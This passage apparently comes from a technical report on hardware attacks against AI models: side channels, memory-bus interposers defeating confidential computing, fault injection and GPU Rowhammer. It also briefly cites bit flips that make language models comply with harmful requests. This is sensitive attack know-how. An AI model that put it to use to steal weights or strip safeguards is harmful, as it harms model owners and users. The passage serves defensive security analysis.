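Power traces can also show whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on hospital records, this could disclose that someone was a patient. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, and the calculations behind that confidence affect power use. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, trained substitute models on similar data, recorded their power use on the same type of chip, and trained a classifier to distinguish traces of records that were in the training data from traces of records that weren't.

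The attack was tested on two microcontrollers. Given one random record from the training data and one from outside it, the attack picked out the training record about 91 per cent of the time in the best case, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The attacker doesn't need to see the model's outputs, but must already have the record being tested and its correct label, know the model's architecture, and be able to run the record through the device. The attack worked best on models that were already vulnerable through their outputs, so its main effect is to weaken the protection a manufacturer gets from hiding those outputs.

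### Timing attacks from a program on the same machine

Some attacks need no probe or antenna. Some Intel server processors include an accelerator called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), which runs faster when many of the numbers it multiplies are zero. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 clock cycles when none of the numbers were zero and 38,747 when all were.

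In their attack, a program on the same server sends inputs to a model and times the answers. A non-zero input takes extra time only if its weight is also non-zero, so the attacker can work out which weights are zero by comparing the times for many random inputs. This took 50 minutes for 64 weights in a single-layer network. The attack does not reveal the values of the non-zero weights, and at the same rate a billion weights would take almost 1,500 years. The timing differences are also hard to measure unless AMX has recently been idle, so a busy server should reveal less.

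Cloud providers often give each customer a separate GPU, but GPUs in the same server may still share the host's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) exploited this with a program that repeatedly times reads of its own data from that memory. The reads take longer when another customer's GPU is using the same memory controller.

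The delay depends more on how widely the other GPU spreads its data across main memory than on how much data it moves. Before a GPU can access main memory, the host has to translate the address using tables that are also stored in that memory, and accessing many different regions requires more lookups. When the other GPU moved data at a constant 4 gigabytes a second, spreading it over a large area instead of a small one slowed the attacker's reads by 80 nanoseconds.

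The length of the slowdown shows how long the other customer's language model takes to generate each answer. Song and colleagues used this to rank the answers by length almost perfectly. They could also tell when the model had refused a request, because refusals were shorter. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for refusals and for other answers, was up to 95.5 per cent.

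The attack works only when the model sends data to main memory continuously, as some models do when they don't fit in the GPU. A commercial-style setup that sent data in bursts gave no usable signal. The attack also failed on about a third of newly started victim programs, usually because the attacker could not tell where one answer ended and the next began.

### Why weights are harder to recover than a cryptographic key

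These timing attacks reveal almost nothing about the values of a model's weights. Correlation power analysis (CPA) can recover weights, but published attacks have mostly done so for small networks or for the first layers of larger ones. In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also worked on BarraCUDA, tested whether CPA could recover a whole deep network.

For every input, the simulated attacker received the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of each running total, with no noise. If the attack fails under these conditions, a better probe measuring the same thing will not help.

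The attacker works weight by weight and layer by layer, so mistakes can affect later guesses. BarraCUDA avoided this problem by using the correct earlier weights whenever it tested a later one.

The main target was an eight-layer image-recognition network with about 550,000 weights, stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Qaiss and colleagues compared this trained network with two copies that had random weights. One copy had weights between −5 and 5, as in BarraCUDA, and the numbers passed from layer to layer grew until they were too large for the 16-bit format. The other used a standard method of choosing starting weights, and the numbers shrank towards zero. In both copies, values in the deeper layers hardly varied. With 10,000 traces, every weight the attacker recovered from the fourth or fifth layer onwards in these copies was wrong. The attack got much further into the trained network.

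In almost every layer, using real photographs as inputs also gave fewer errors than using random pixels, probably because photographs produce more varied values deep in the network. Many attacks on neural networks have used random inputs, copying the usual practice in attacks on ciphers.

Even with photographs, the attack needed far more traces than one on AES, a widely used cipher:

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces | Result |
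|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 | 16 key bytes | Under 10 | Exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000 | Copy as accurate as the original |
| Same network | 8 | 550,000 weights | 150,000 | Some weights still not exact |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 | Copy as accurate as the original |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | 200,000 | Failed in the second-to-last layer |

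One reason for the difference is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number holds only about three significant decimal digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers get larger. The gap is about 0.00006 around 0.1 and about 0.0078 between 8 and 16.

Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a weight is 0.09998 or the next possible value, 0.10004. The input is 1 and the running total is 8, so the new total should be 8.09998 or 8.10004. The chip can't store either number and rounds both to 8.10156. The two weights therefore produce the same signal, as do 125 other nearby weight values. A different input or running total may make the two results round differently, but with numbers of this size that happens in only about one run in 128.

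The problem gets worse as the running total grows. Qaiss and colleagues found that neighbouring weights gave the same product for about 25 per cent of inputs. After the addition, the second weight in a sum was indistinguishable from its neighbour for about 50 per cent of inputs, and the last weights in long sums were indistinguishable from theirs for nearly all inputs. Ciphers don't have this problem because their designers ensure that a small change in the key changes the result drastically.

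The other reason is that data becomes less varied as it moves through a network. An image-recognition network has to give the same answer for many different pictures of a cat, so it gradually discards the differences between them. CPA relies on such differences. If an input is nearly always zero, for example, the weight it is multiplied by almost never affects the running total, so the traces contain very little information about that weight.

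As a result, the number of traces needed rises steeply with depth. In VGG-11, a standard image-recognition network, an approximate copy of the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Qaiss and colleagues reduced the number needed by choosing, for each weight, the position in the image where its inputs varied most. Without this step, even 40,000 traces were not enough for VGG-11.

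Depth mattered more than size in these tests. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers, and the attack failed on it even with ten times as many traces. That attempt took about 2,400 GPU hours and cost over $5,000. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that the method can scale to language models such as GPT-3, which has 96 layers. They did not test a language model or a network with integer weights, which many small devices use. Integer sums normally involve no rounding until the end, so one of the two obstacles could largely disappear for those networks.

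### Why an approximate copy is much cheaper

Even with 150,000 traces, the attacker could not recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly, but 5,000 were enough to make a copy as accurate as the original. This is possible because the rounding that hides a weight's last digits from the attacker also keeps those digits from having much effect on the result.

Other operations in the network remove errors too. For example, the function that turns negative numbers into zero gives the same result whether a value is correctly −3 or slightly off at −2.9. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount and followed the running total. After a few more additions, the total matched the original network's more than 80 per cent of the time.

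If all the inputs to a layer are zero or positive, reversing the sign of every weight in a sum hardly changes the signal, so an attacker can copy the weights with the wrong signs. In the last layer, this mistake made the copied network consistently misidentify one type of object. An attacker can find the error by testing the copy on a few labelled pictures, then reverse the signs again.

The approximate copy was also as good as an exact one for making adversarial examples. Even an incomplete copy can save an attacker money. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, which took much less training data than starting from scratch. An attacker can tell where recovery starts to fail because the best guess for each weight no longer stands out from the other guesses.

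### What noise and parallel hardware do to the signal

With a small amount of simulated noise, attacking the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. Doubling the noise raised this to about 400,000, and when the noise was doubled again, 800,000 traces were not enough.

Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level by adjusting their simulation until it performed about as well as BarraCUDA had on real hardware. When the weights were random and the simulated attack was given the correct earlier values, it recovered 86 per cent of the weights in the first layer of EfficientNet from 12.24 million traces. They then attacked a trained EfficientNet and let mistakes carry over from one weight to the next. With the same noise and number of traces, the attack recovered only 33.9 per cent of the weights in the first layer exactly, and 1.74 per cent in the second. Near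 misses could still be useful, but the attack made too many errors to continue into deeper layers.

This noise level comes from an attack that modelled one GPU thread and treated the others as noise. Parallel hardware can make a weight harder or easier to find, depending on what the parallel circuits have in common.

In the FPGA design that Brosch and colleagues tested, the multipliers shared an input and hid one another's weights, so an attacker would need a local probe that picked up no more than four of them. Parallel encryption circuits, by contrast, usually process different inputs, so their power use behaves more like ordinary noise, which an attacker can average out.

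Kraken exploited the fact that many threads in a GPU share a weight. But each result that the RTX 4090 stored while running Llama 3.2 1B depended on eight 16-bit weights, which have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, too many to test.

Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid most of this work by keeping seven of the eight inputs constant. The attacker then has to guess only one weight and a single number for the combined contribution of the seven constant inputs. This leaves about 2⁴⁴ combinations for each weight, which is feasible with enough computing power. In a language model, however, keeping the inputs constant is as difficult as setting them to zero.

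### How the attacks may improve

An attacker may not need to recover all of a model's weights. Many companies take an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and adapt it to their own purposes. A common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With B at 2,048 by 8 and A at 8 by 2,048, the company trains only 32,768 new weights, less than 1 per cent as many. Horvath and colleagues argue that a thief who recognises the open model needs to extract only the new weights.

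This would make the task much smaller, but their experiments targeted individual weights in an open model, not a LoRA adaptation. Companies can also add BA to W before they install the model, which changes every number in the matrix. LoRA usually adapts many layers, so the attacker still has to attack the deep ones. The original weights should help there, because they give the attacker a good first estimate of the inputs to each layer.

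Attackers may also get more information from each trace, because a language model applies the same weights to every token in a prompt. A longer prompt therefore provides more measurements of each weight in a single run, and an attacker could combine them as Kraken did. Horvath and colleagues caution that a probe in any one position captures only some of these measurements.

Another approach combines a side channel with carefully chosen queries instead of using CPA. It relies on the function that turns negative numbers into zero, which in effect switches a neuron on or off. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues used a side channel only to find out whether two inputs left a neuron in the same state (*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, 2024). The attacker can then vary the inputs to find where the neuron switches.

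For a neuron with two inputs, the switching points satisfy

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0

Suppose the neuron switches at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 and again at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. Then 2w₁ + b = 0 and w₂ + b = 0, so w₁, w₂ and b are in the ratio 1 : 2 : −2. The side channel also shows on which side of the boundary the neuron is active, which determines the signs. The overall scale remains unknown, but the attacker can compensate for it in the next layer.

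The side channel only has to reveal whether each neuron is on or off, which is much easier than distinguishing thousands of possible weights. The attacker needs the model's final answer but not its confidence scores. Coqueret and colleagues tested the measurement on 12 neurons in software that takes the same time whether a neuron is on or off. This prevents timing attacks, but the physical signal still revealed the neurons' states. They expect lower success rates on some other devices. Qaiss and colleagues add that earlier query-based attacks of this type worked only on fairly small, simple networks and typically relied on 64-bit arithmetic, whereas modern models usually use 16 bits or fewer.

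## What can be learned by tapping the memory bus?

Before a data-centre GPU runs a model, the host computer loads the weights into its main memory and sends them to the GPU over PCIe. Main memory sits in removable modules on the motherboard. Anyone who can open the server can put a device called an interposer between a module and its socket and record the traffic on the memory bus. If the weights crossed this bus unencrypted, the attacker could copy them exactly, without the statistics that power analysis needs. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by encrypting the weights.

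### What confidential computing encrypts

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as a way to separate three roles. A cloud company runs the chip, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. On a server, the customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer that the host's software can start and stop but should not be able to look into. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

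Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key. A circuit in the processor uses this key to encrypt the machine's data on the way to memory and decrypt it on the way back. The GPU does not have the key, so the driver in the virtual machine encrypts data for the GPU separately and puts it in a staging buffer, a part of main memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

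Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University traced this path on the H100. The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it, including 32 for the eight engines that copy data in bulk. Each channel also has a counter that goes up with every transfer and forms part of the encryption. As a result, the same data looks different each time it crosses PCIe, and the GPU rejects any old message an attacker resends.

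| Where the data is | Protection on an H100 system |
|---|---|
| Host's main memory | Encryption by the host processor, without a counter |
| Staging buffer and PCIe | Encryption with a counter, plus a check for changes |
| Labels and pointers of some command queues | None |
| GPU memory | No encryption, but a firewall blocks the host |
| NVLink, the direct link between GPUs | None |

Gu and colleagues intercepted the commands that the driver sends to the GPU's control processor and found that the contents were encrypted but the labels and pointers were unprotected. An attacker on the host could see when commands arrived, and might be able to repeat or skip some of them by changing the pointers. Large memory transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. These leaks expose the GPU's activity rather than the weights. However, Gu and colleagues could not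 fully check the path that the weights take, because Nvidia does not publish the source code of the software that handles it. They observed the software collecting the keys, but inferred the rest of the process.

Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, should close some of the gaps. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the B100 encrypts its memory and NVLink, but no cloud provider offered the chip in confidential mode at the time, so the researchers could not test it.

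The GPU still depends on the host. Gu and colleagues explain that the confidential virtual machine holds the model before the GPU receives it, holds the keys for the transfer, and runs the program that checks the GPU's attestation report. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes, for example, that Google's confidential H100 service runs on Intel TDX. A model on such a service is therefore only as safe as Intel's encryption of ordinary memory.

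### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Intel encrypts main memory with a method called AES-XTS, which turns a 16-byte block of data P into ciphertext C:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

E stands for AES encryption with the secret key. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. T is a value that the processor calculates from the block's address, so the same data is encrypted differently at each address.

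However, nothing in the formula changes over time, so if a program writes zeros to an address, then ones, then zeros again, the first and third ciphertexts are identical. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. An observer who knows what data produced a ciphertext will recognise that data whenever it returns to the same address, and can gradually build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to data.

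A dictionary is practical only when the data has few possible values. A 16-byte block of weights holds eight 16-bit numbers, which have 2¹²⁸ combinations, so this method will not reveal a model's weights directly. Cryptographic software is a much better target because it often picks values from a short table.

To sign a message, such software typically multiplies a fixed point on a mathematical curve by a secret number. To save time, it calculates a table of small multiples in advance and then works through the secret a few bits at a time. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 2⁴ = 16 entries, one for each value from 0000 to 1111. For a secret that begins 1011 0010 1011, the program uses entries 11, 2 and 11.

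An attacker who has matched each entry to its ciphertext can identify every entry the program fetches. Each fetch reveals four bits, so 64 fetches cover a 256-bit secret.

Programmers often try to prevent leaks with constant-time code, which takes the same time and uses the same addresses whatever the secret is. Here, the program would read all 16 entries at every step and keep only the one it needs. But it still has to store that entry, and at any given address the stored copy has only 16 possible ciphertexts. As The Hacker News (2025) points out, deterministic memory encryption can therefore defeat constant-time code.

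In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the secret multiplier is not the signing key itself but a random number k, which the program uses for a single signature. The signature contains two public numbers, r and s:

s = (h + r × d) / k

Here h is a fingerprint of the message and d is the signing key. (The real calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime, but the algebra is the same.) An attacker who has recovered k can rearrange the equation:

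d = (s × k − h) / r

With small made-up numbers, if h = 4, r = 3, d = 7 and k = 5, then s = (4 + 21) / 5 = 5. The attacker knows every value except d, and calculates it as (5 × 5 − 4) / 3 = 7. Observing one signature is therefore enough to recover the key and sign other messages with it.

### How TEE.fail obtained Intel's key

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used this weakness against servers with DDR5, the current generation of main memory, in an attack made public in October 2025. Chuang and colleagues tapped the memory bus for under $1,000, whereas an earlier study had put the cost at around $170,000. They built the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser, an instrument for capturing digital signals.

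The interposer could observe only one memory channel. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, which gives a DDR5 server 16 channels, so most of the traffic would have passed the interposer by. The team dealt with this in four steps:

1. They worked out which addresses belonged to which memory module.
2. They changed the operating system so that it placed the data they wanted on the channel they were watching.
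3. They flushed the processor's caches, which forced it to fetch the data from main memory again.
4. They controlled when the protected program ran, so that the logic analyser recorded the right moment.

Steps 2 to 4 require control of the host's software, but confidential computing is supposed to withstand an attacker who has that.

Chuang and colleagues targeted a small protected program from Intel that certifies the server. It holds the Provisioning Certification Key, which is used to prove that reports come from a genuine Intel processor. Both TDX and SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs, depend on this key. The researchers extracted it by watching a single signing operation. The machine had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest level of trust, so the attack did not rely on a missing security update.

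With this key, the team could approve attestation keys of their own and sign any report with them. A computer with no protection could then pass as a genuine TDX machine. They demonstrated this on BuilderNet, a system that assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Its operator could have extracted secrets and traded ahead of users without detection.

The same method works on other secrets in memory, so protecting Intel's key better would not be enough. The team took a key directly from a protected program on Secret, a blockchain network for private contracts, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors have a feature that stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer can still record the same ciphertext on the bus.

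### Borrowing another computer's GPU

The most important result for AI workloads concerns dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. Chuang and colleagues ran two dstack applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without TEE protection. They presented a forged TDX report with a genuine Nvidia report from a GPU in another computer, and the applications passed Nvidia's attestation check.

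The attack defeated the binding between host and GPU, not the GPU's own silicon. The team did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip or read its memory. Nvidia's report proves that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware, but the customer relies on the confidential virtual machine to ensure that this GPU is doing the work. Once attackers can forge the virtual machine's report, they can replace its software and fetch the GPU report from a genuine GPU in any other computer. Demanding a new report each time would not help, since the attackers could forward the request to that computer.

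A customer who trusts the two reports may upload a model to a machine whose operator can read it. The operator then gets every weight exactly, however deep the network is, whereas depth is an obstacle for power analysis. This attack only works if the customer sends the model to the attacker's machine, so a company that runs its models on its own servers is at greater risk from someone who taps those servers directly.

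### WireTap and Battering RAM

WireTap and Battering RAM, which came out shortly before TEE.fail, attacked DDR4, the previous generation of memory. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of their interposers at $50 to $1,000.

WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, as did most of the TEE.fail team. Its interposer was passive, so it recorded traffic without altering it. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers slowed the memory bus to a speed that second-hand equipment could handle, then extracted an SGX attestation key. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 memory and from SGX to whole virtual machines.

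Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and two British universities, used an active interposer to change the address signals so that two different addresses led to the same place in memory. An attacker could then reach protected data through an address that the processor did not guard. Intel (2025) acknowledges that this let the researchers read and write memory protected by SGX. Battering RAM mainly broke integrity, the guarantee that nobody has altered the data, rather than confidentiality, which was mainly what WireTap broke.

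DDR5 sends commands in a different format, which makes the address trick impractical. For about a year, the known attacks on DDR5 could only observe traffic on the memory bus.

### Making the processor read old data

That changed in September 2026 with *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), by several of the Battering RAM researchers and others from ETH Zurich and Google. Their interposer costs $159 in parts, takes minutes to install and runs at full DDR5 speed, so the attacker does not have to slow the server down.

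DDRop makes the memory discard selected writes. When the processor sends a write command, the interposer introduces an error into it. The memory module detects the error, ignores the command and sends an alert, which the interposer blocks. The old data stays in place, and because it is correctly encrypted, the processor later accepts it as current. The attack works because the system lacks freshness, a guarantee that memory returns the latest value written to an address.

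On Intel TDX, DDRop targets page tables, the lists that determine which parts of memory a virtual machine can use. Intel's trusted firmware fills each new table with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps whatever the attacker left there earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then access any address in memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. That customer's data has a different key, so anything they wrote there turned into random bits when the processor decrypted it. The debug bit therefore had a 50 per cent chance of coming out as 1, and five independent attempts would give about a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation still looked normal.

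DDRop also started its own virtual machine and replaced the record of its software with a trusted machine's record. Intel's firmware then signed a report containing the false record. DDRop therefore did not need the stolen key that TEE.fail needed to forge such reports.

### Why Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks

Neither Intel nor AMD regards these attacks as flaws in its products. Intel says that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It cites a 2021 document that already stated these limits, and did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does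 not cover physical attacks.

Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs for exactly the purpose that the manufacturers exclude. Intel and AMD designed the technology for data centres, where the operator handles physical security, but many applications use it so that their users do not have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine located anywhere, provided that it presents a valid attestation report.

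These attacks are possible even in a guarded data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that technicians or contractors could carry them out, someone could tamper with the hardware during delivery, or authorities could compel a provider to grant access. For DDRop, the attacker needs only one short visit and can do the rest through software.

The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts the provider's staff and mainly fears hackers or other customers. It is harder to defend for a confidential GPU, because Nvidia's design encrypts PCIe traffic in case an attacker taps that link, and someone who can do that can usually reach the memory sockets on the same motherboard. The manufacturers have also had to deal with software-only attacks such as *Mior* (2026), which broke SEV-SNP, read protected memory and forged attestation reports.

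### What better memory encryption would cost

The most complete remedy is to encrypt memory the way the H100 encrypts PCIe traffic. A counter would change the ciphertext after every write, so an attacker could no longer match it against a dictionary of known ciphertexts. An integrity tag, a short code calculated from the data and a secret key, would expose any alteration. The processor would also have to prevent an attacker from restoring an old block together with its old counter and tag.

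Chuang and colleagues point out that SGX on earlier consumer processors had stronger protection, but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel gave up that protection on servers to support up to 1 TB. If the protection stored an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag for every 64-byte block, 1 TB of memory would need another 250 GB. The processor can't keep that much on the chip, so it would have to store most of it in the same exposed memory and check it through a chain of further codes that ends in a value on the chip. Each check can require additional memory accesses, which slow the server down.

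Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption circuit through an update, so existing servers cannot get this protection that way. Recent Intel processors have an optional mode that adds integrity tags. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but it provides no freshness and does not help against a passive interposer, which alters nothing. With the mode on, DDRop could no longer tamper with another customer's virtual machine, but it could still forge the report of the attacker's own virtual machine.

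The manufacturers' later changes have mostly concerned other parts of the system. In February 2026, Linux gained initial support for encrypting the PCIe link in hardware, which Gu and colleagues describe as a step towards letting GPUs access a virtual machine's private memory directly. Direct access should reduce the work of copying data through the staging buffer, but data in main memory will still depend on the host processor's encryption. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but these are for specialised security-critical systems and do not change SEV-SNP servers.

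### Checking where the machine is

Customers can also refuse to trust a machine unless they know who has physical control of it. Intel suggests that owners identify their machines by the certificates used in attestation. A customer can then accept only processors on an approved list. A key stolen from a server in someone's garage would be useless because its certificate would not be on the list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists, or checks that a machine is in a recognised cloud data centre.

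These measures are cheap and work with existing hardware, but they require customers to trust the operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. A technician who installs an interposer in an approved server can still use that server's key. Lists also exclude small providers that cannot prove how well they guard their machines, and someone has to update them whenever a provider replaces a processor.

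The customer must also be sure that they are connected to the machine that produced the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for secure websites. An attacker could show the customer a valid report from a legitimate server while diverting the connection to another machine. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

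## What can be gained by making the chip err?

DDRop makes a memory module discard data it should have stored. It is an example of fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs hardware to cause an error they can use. The error may let the attacker start their own software on a chip, expose a key or ruin a model's answers. Some of these attacks require tools on the board or an opened package, but a program alone can cause faults in the memory of some GPUs.

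### Voltage drops, magnetic pulses and light

A processor works in steps set by a clock. At each tick, its registers store whatever their input wires carry, so signals must pass through the logic gates between registers before the next tick. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If the supply voltage drops very briefly, some signals arrive late and the registers store old or incomplete values. The voltage then recovers, and the chip continues with a wrong number or without having executed an instruction.

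An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil above the chip has a similar effect because it induces currents in the chip's wiring. It acts on a smaller area than a voltage drop, which reaches everything on the same supply line. A laser is even more precise, but the attacker has to open the package. Silicon lets infrared light through, so the attacker can aim at the back of the die, where no metal wiring blocks the beam. The light releases charge in the transistors it hits, and enough charge can switch a gate or flip a stored bit.

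### Skipping a check at start-up

Start-up code is an attractive target because the root of trust uses it to decide which software the chip will run. In simplified form, the decision takes two lines:

```
if signature_is_wrong(firmware): stop()
run(firmware)
```

When a chip starts, it normally checks the firmware's signature and stops if someone has altered the firmware. If a fault makes the processor skip that check, it runs the altered firmware. The attacker doesn't need the manufacturer's signing key, and can restart the chip and try again until a fault comes at the right moment. A chip's owner could attack a licence check in the same way.

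In 2021, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues at TU Berlin attacked AMD's secure processor, which manages the keys for AMD's confidential virtual machines, with a voltage drop. Their paper, *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, covers all three processor generations that then supported this technology. The fault made the start-up code accept their own signing key, so they could load their own firmware and decrypt a virtual machine's memory. They also extracted the secrets behind the processor's attestation keys, which let an attacker forge reports as TEE.fail did with Intel's key. AMD could not fix the start-up code in processors it had already sold, because it is in read-only memory. Two years later, researchers at the same university used a voltage drop to take control of the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot.

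Faults can also expose a key directly. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton described this in 1997 for RSA, a signature scheme with a public number n that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. To save time, software often does the calculation once with remainders after division by p and once with remainders after division by q, then combines the results. If a fault spoils only the p half, the correct signature s and the faulty signature s′ still have the same remainder after division by q. Their difference is therefore a multiple of q:

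q = greatest common divisor of (s′ − s) and n

With p = 5 and q = 11, n is 55. If the correct signature is 13 and the faulty one is 24, the difference is 11, which is q. Dividing 55 by 11 gives p, and the attacker can then calculate the signing key.

A chip can prevent this by verifying each signature before releasing it. Start-up code can also repeat its check, preferably after a random delay so that the attacker can't easily time a second fault. An attacker who disturbs both checks can still get past them. Repeating a check that runs once at start-up takes very little time, but doing all of a neural network's arithmetic twice would roughly halve an accelerator's speed.

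Sensors can reset the chip when its voltage, clock or exposure to light goes outside a permitted range. The range is hard to choose because an accelerator's voltage also fluctuates when its workload changes suddenly. A very sensitive detector would interrupt normal work, while a less sensitive one would miss small disturbances. Light sensors cover only the area around them, so a focused laser may miss them all.

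### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

Rowhammer attacks flip bits in memory by repeatedly reading data stored nearby. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and arrange the cells in rows. To read a cell, the chip has to open its whole row, which drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. The chip regularly refreshes every row to restore its charge, so the attacker has to open a neighbouring row often enough to flip a bit before the next refresh.

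*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this problem on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card that cloud providers also rent out. Researchers had known about the problem in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. The card's GDDR6 memory sits in separate chips around the GPU, unlike the HBM inside a data-centre GPU's package. The card refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, and the weakest cell in the tests flipped after a nearby row was opened about 12,300 times.

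The memory has a defence called target row refresh, which tracks frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early. On the A6000, it appears to track up to 16 rows in each bank, a section of memory that can have only one row open at a time, so an attacker has to open at least 17 rows in turn to overwhelm it. A single GPU thread needs about 300 nanoseconds per read, which allows some 76,000 reads between refreshes, or only about 4,500 for each of 17 rows. Many threads running in parallel opened 24 rows about 16,400 times each. Testing four banks for about 30 hours each revealed eight bits that flipped.

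### What one flipped bit does to a model

Eight flips are very few in 48 GB of memory, but a single one can ruin a neural network. A 16-bit floating-point weight has one sign bit, five bits for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. Apart from special cases, its value is

±2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14, or 01110 in binary, and f is 0. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, which changes the weight to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead changes it only to about 0.5005. The first exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, so an attacker who flips that bit can usually make the weight much larger.

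Lin and colleagues tested four of their bit flips on five image-recognition networks. Two hit the first exponent bit. In the worst case, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26 to 0.02 per cent. That was the most damaging of 50 attempts, each with a different weight at the weak spot, but eight attempts were enough to cut the networks' accuracy by more than 99 per cent on average. The other two flips hit bits in the fraction and had almost no effect. None of the flips the team found could hit the first exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

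The attacker's program had to take turns with the victim's on the same GPU. It also relied on a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, so it could free the vulnerable memory just before the victim loaded the model. Carefully chosen bit flips can do subtler damage. In *PrisonBreak* (2025), Coalson, Woo and colleagues needed at most 25 flips to make language models comply with harmful requests.

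### From a flipped bit to control of the host

In April 2026, three research teams showed that Rowhammer on a GPU can give an ordinary program control of the whole computer. They attacked the GPU's page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory and stop programs from accessing one another's data. The GPU stores these tables in the same vulnerable memory as other data.

The attacker first finds a weak bit and gets the driver to place one of the attacker's page tables there. Flipping the bit changes an entry so that it points to another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker can then edit that second table like ordinary data to reach any location in the GPU's memory. Each entry also has a field that determines whether the address is in the GPU's memory or the host's. Changing this field lets the attacker reach the host's memory too, unless something else blocks it.

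Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards in *GDDRHammer*. They flipped bits on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, but on none of eight cards from Nvidia's newer Ada generation. The number of flips ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte, and only about 9 per cent were in a usable position. Once the team had found a usable flip, the attack reached the host's memory in an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues changed the page directory, which is one level above the page tables. Their targets included the GeForce RTX 3060, a common consumer card. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that they caused 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on the A6000.

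Both attacks reach the host only if its IOMMU is off. This component limits which parts of main memory a device can access, and it is off by default on many computers. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gained full administrator rights on the host even with the IOMMU on. It corrupted data that the GPU is allowed to write and that Nvidia's driver on the host trusts, causing the driver to write to the wrong places.

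GPUBreach can also be used to steal models. With access to all of the GPU's memory, Lin and colleagues read a language model's weights and extracted secret keys from Nvidia's cryptography software. They also altered one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, which reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to zero. Checking the weights for changes would not have revealed this attack.

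### Why error correction can fail

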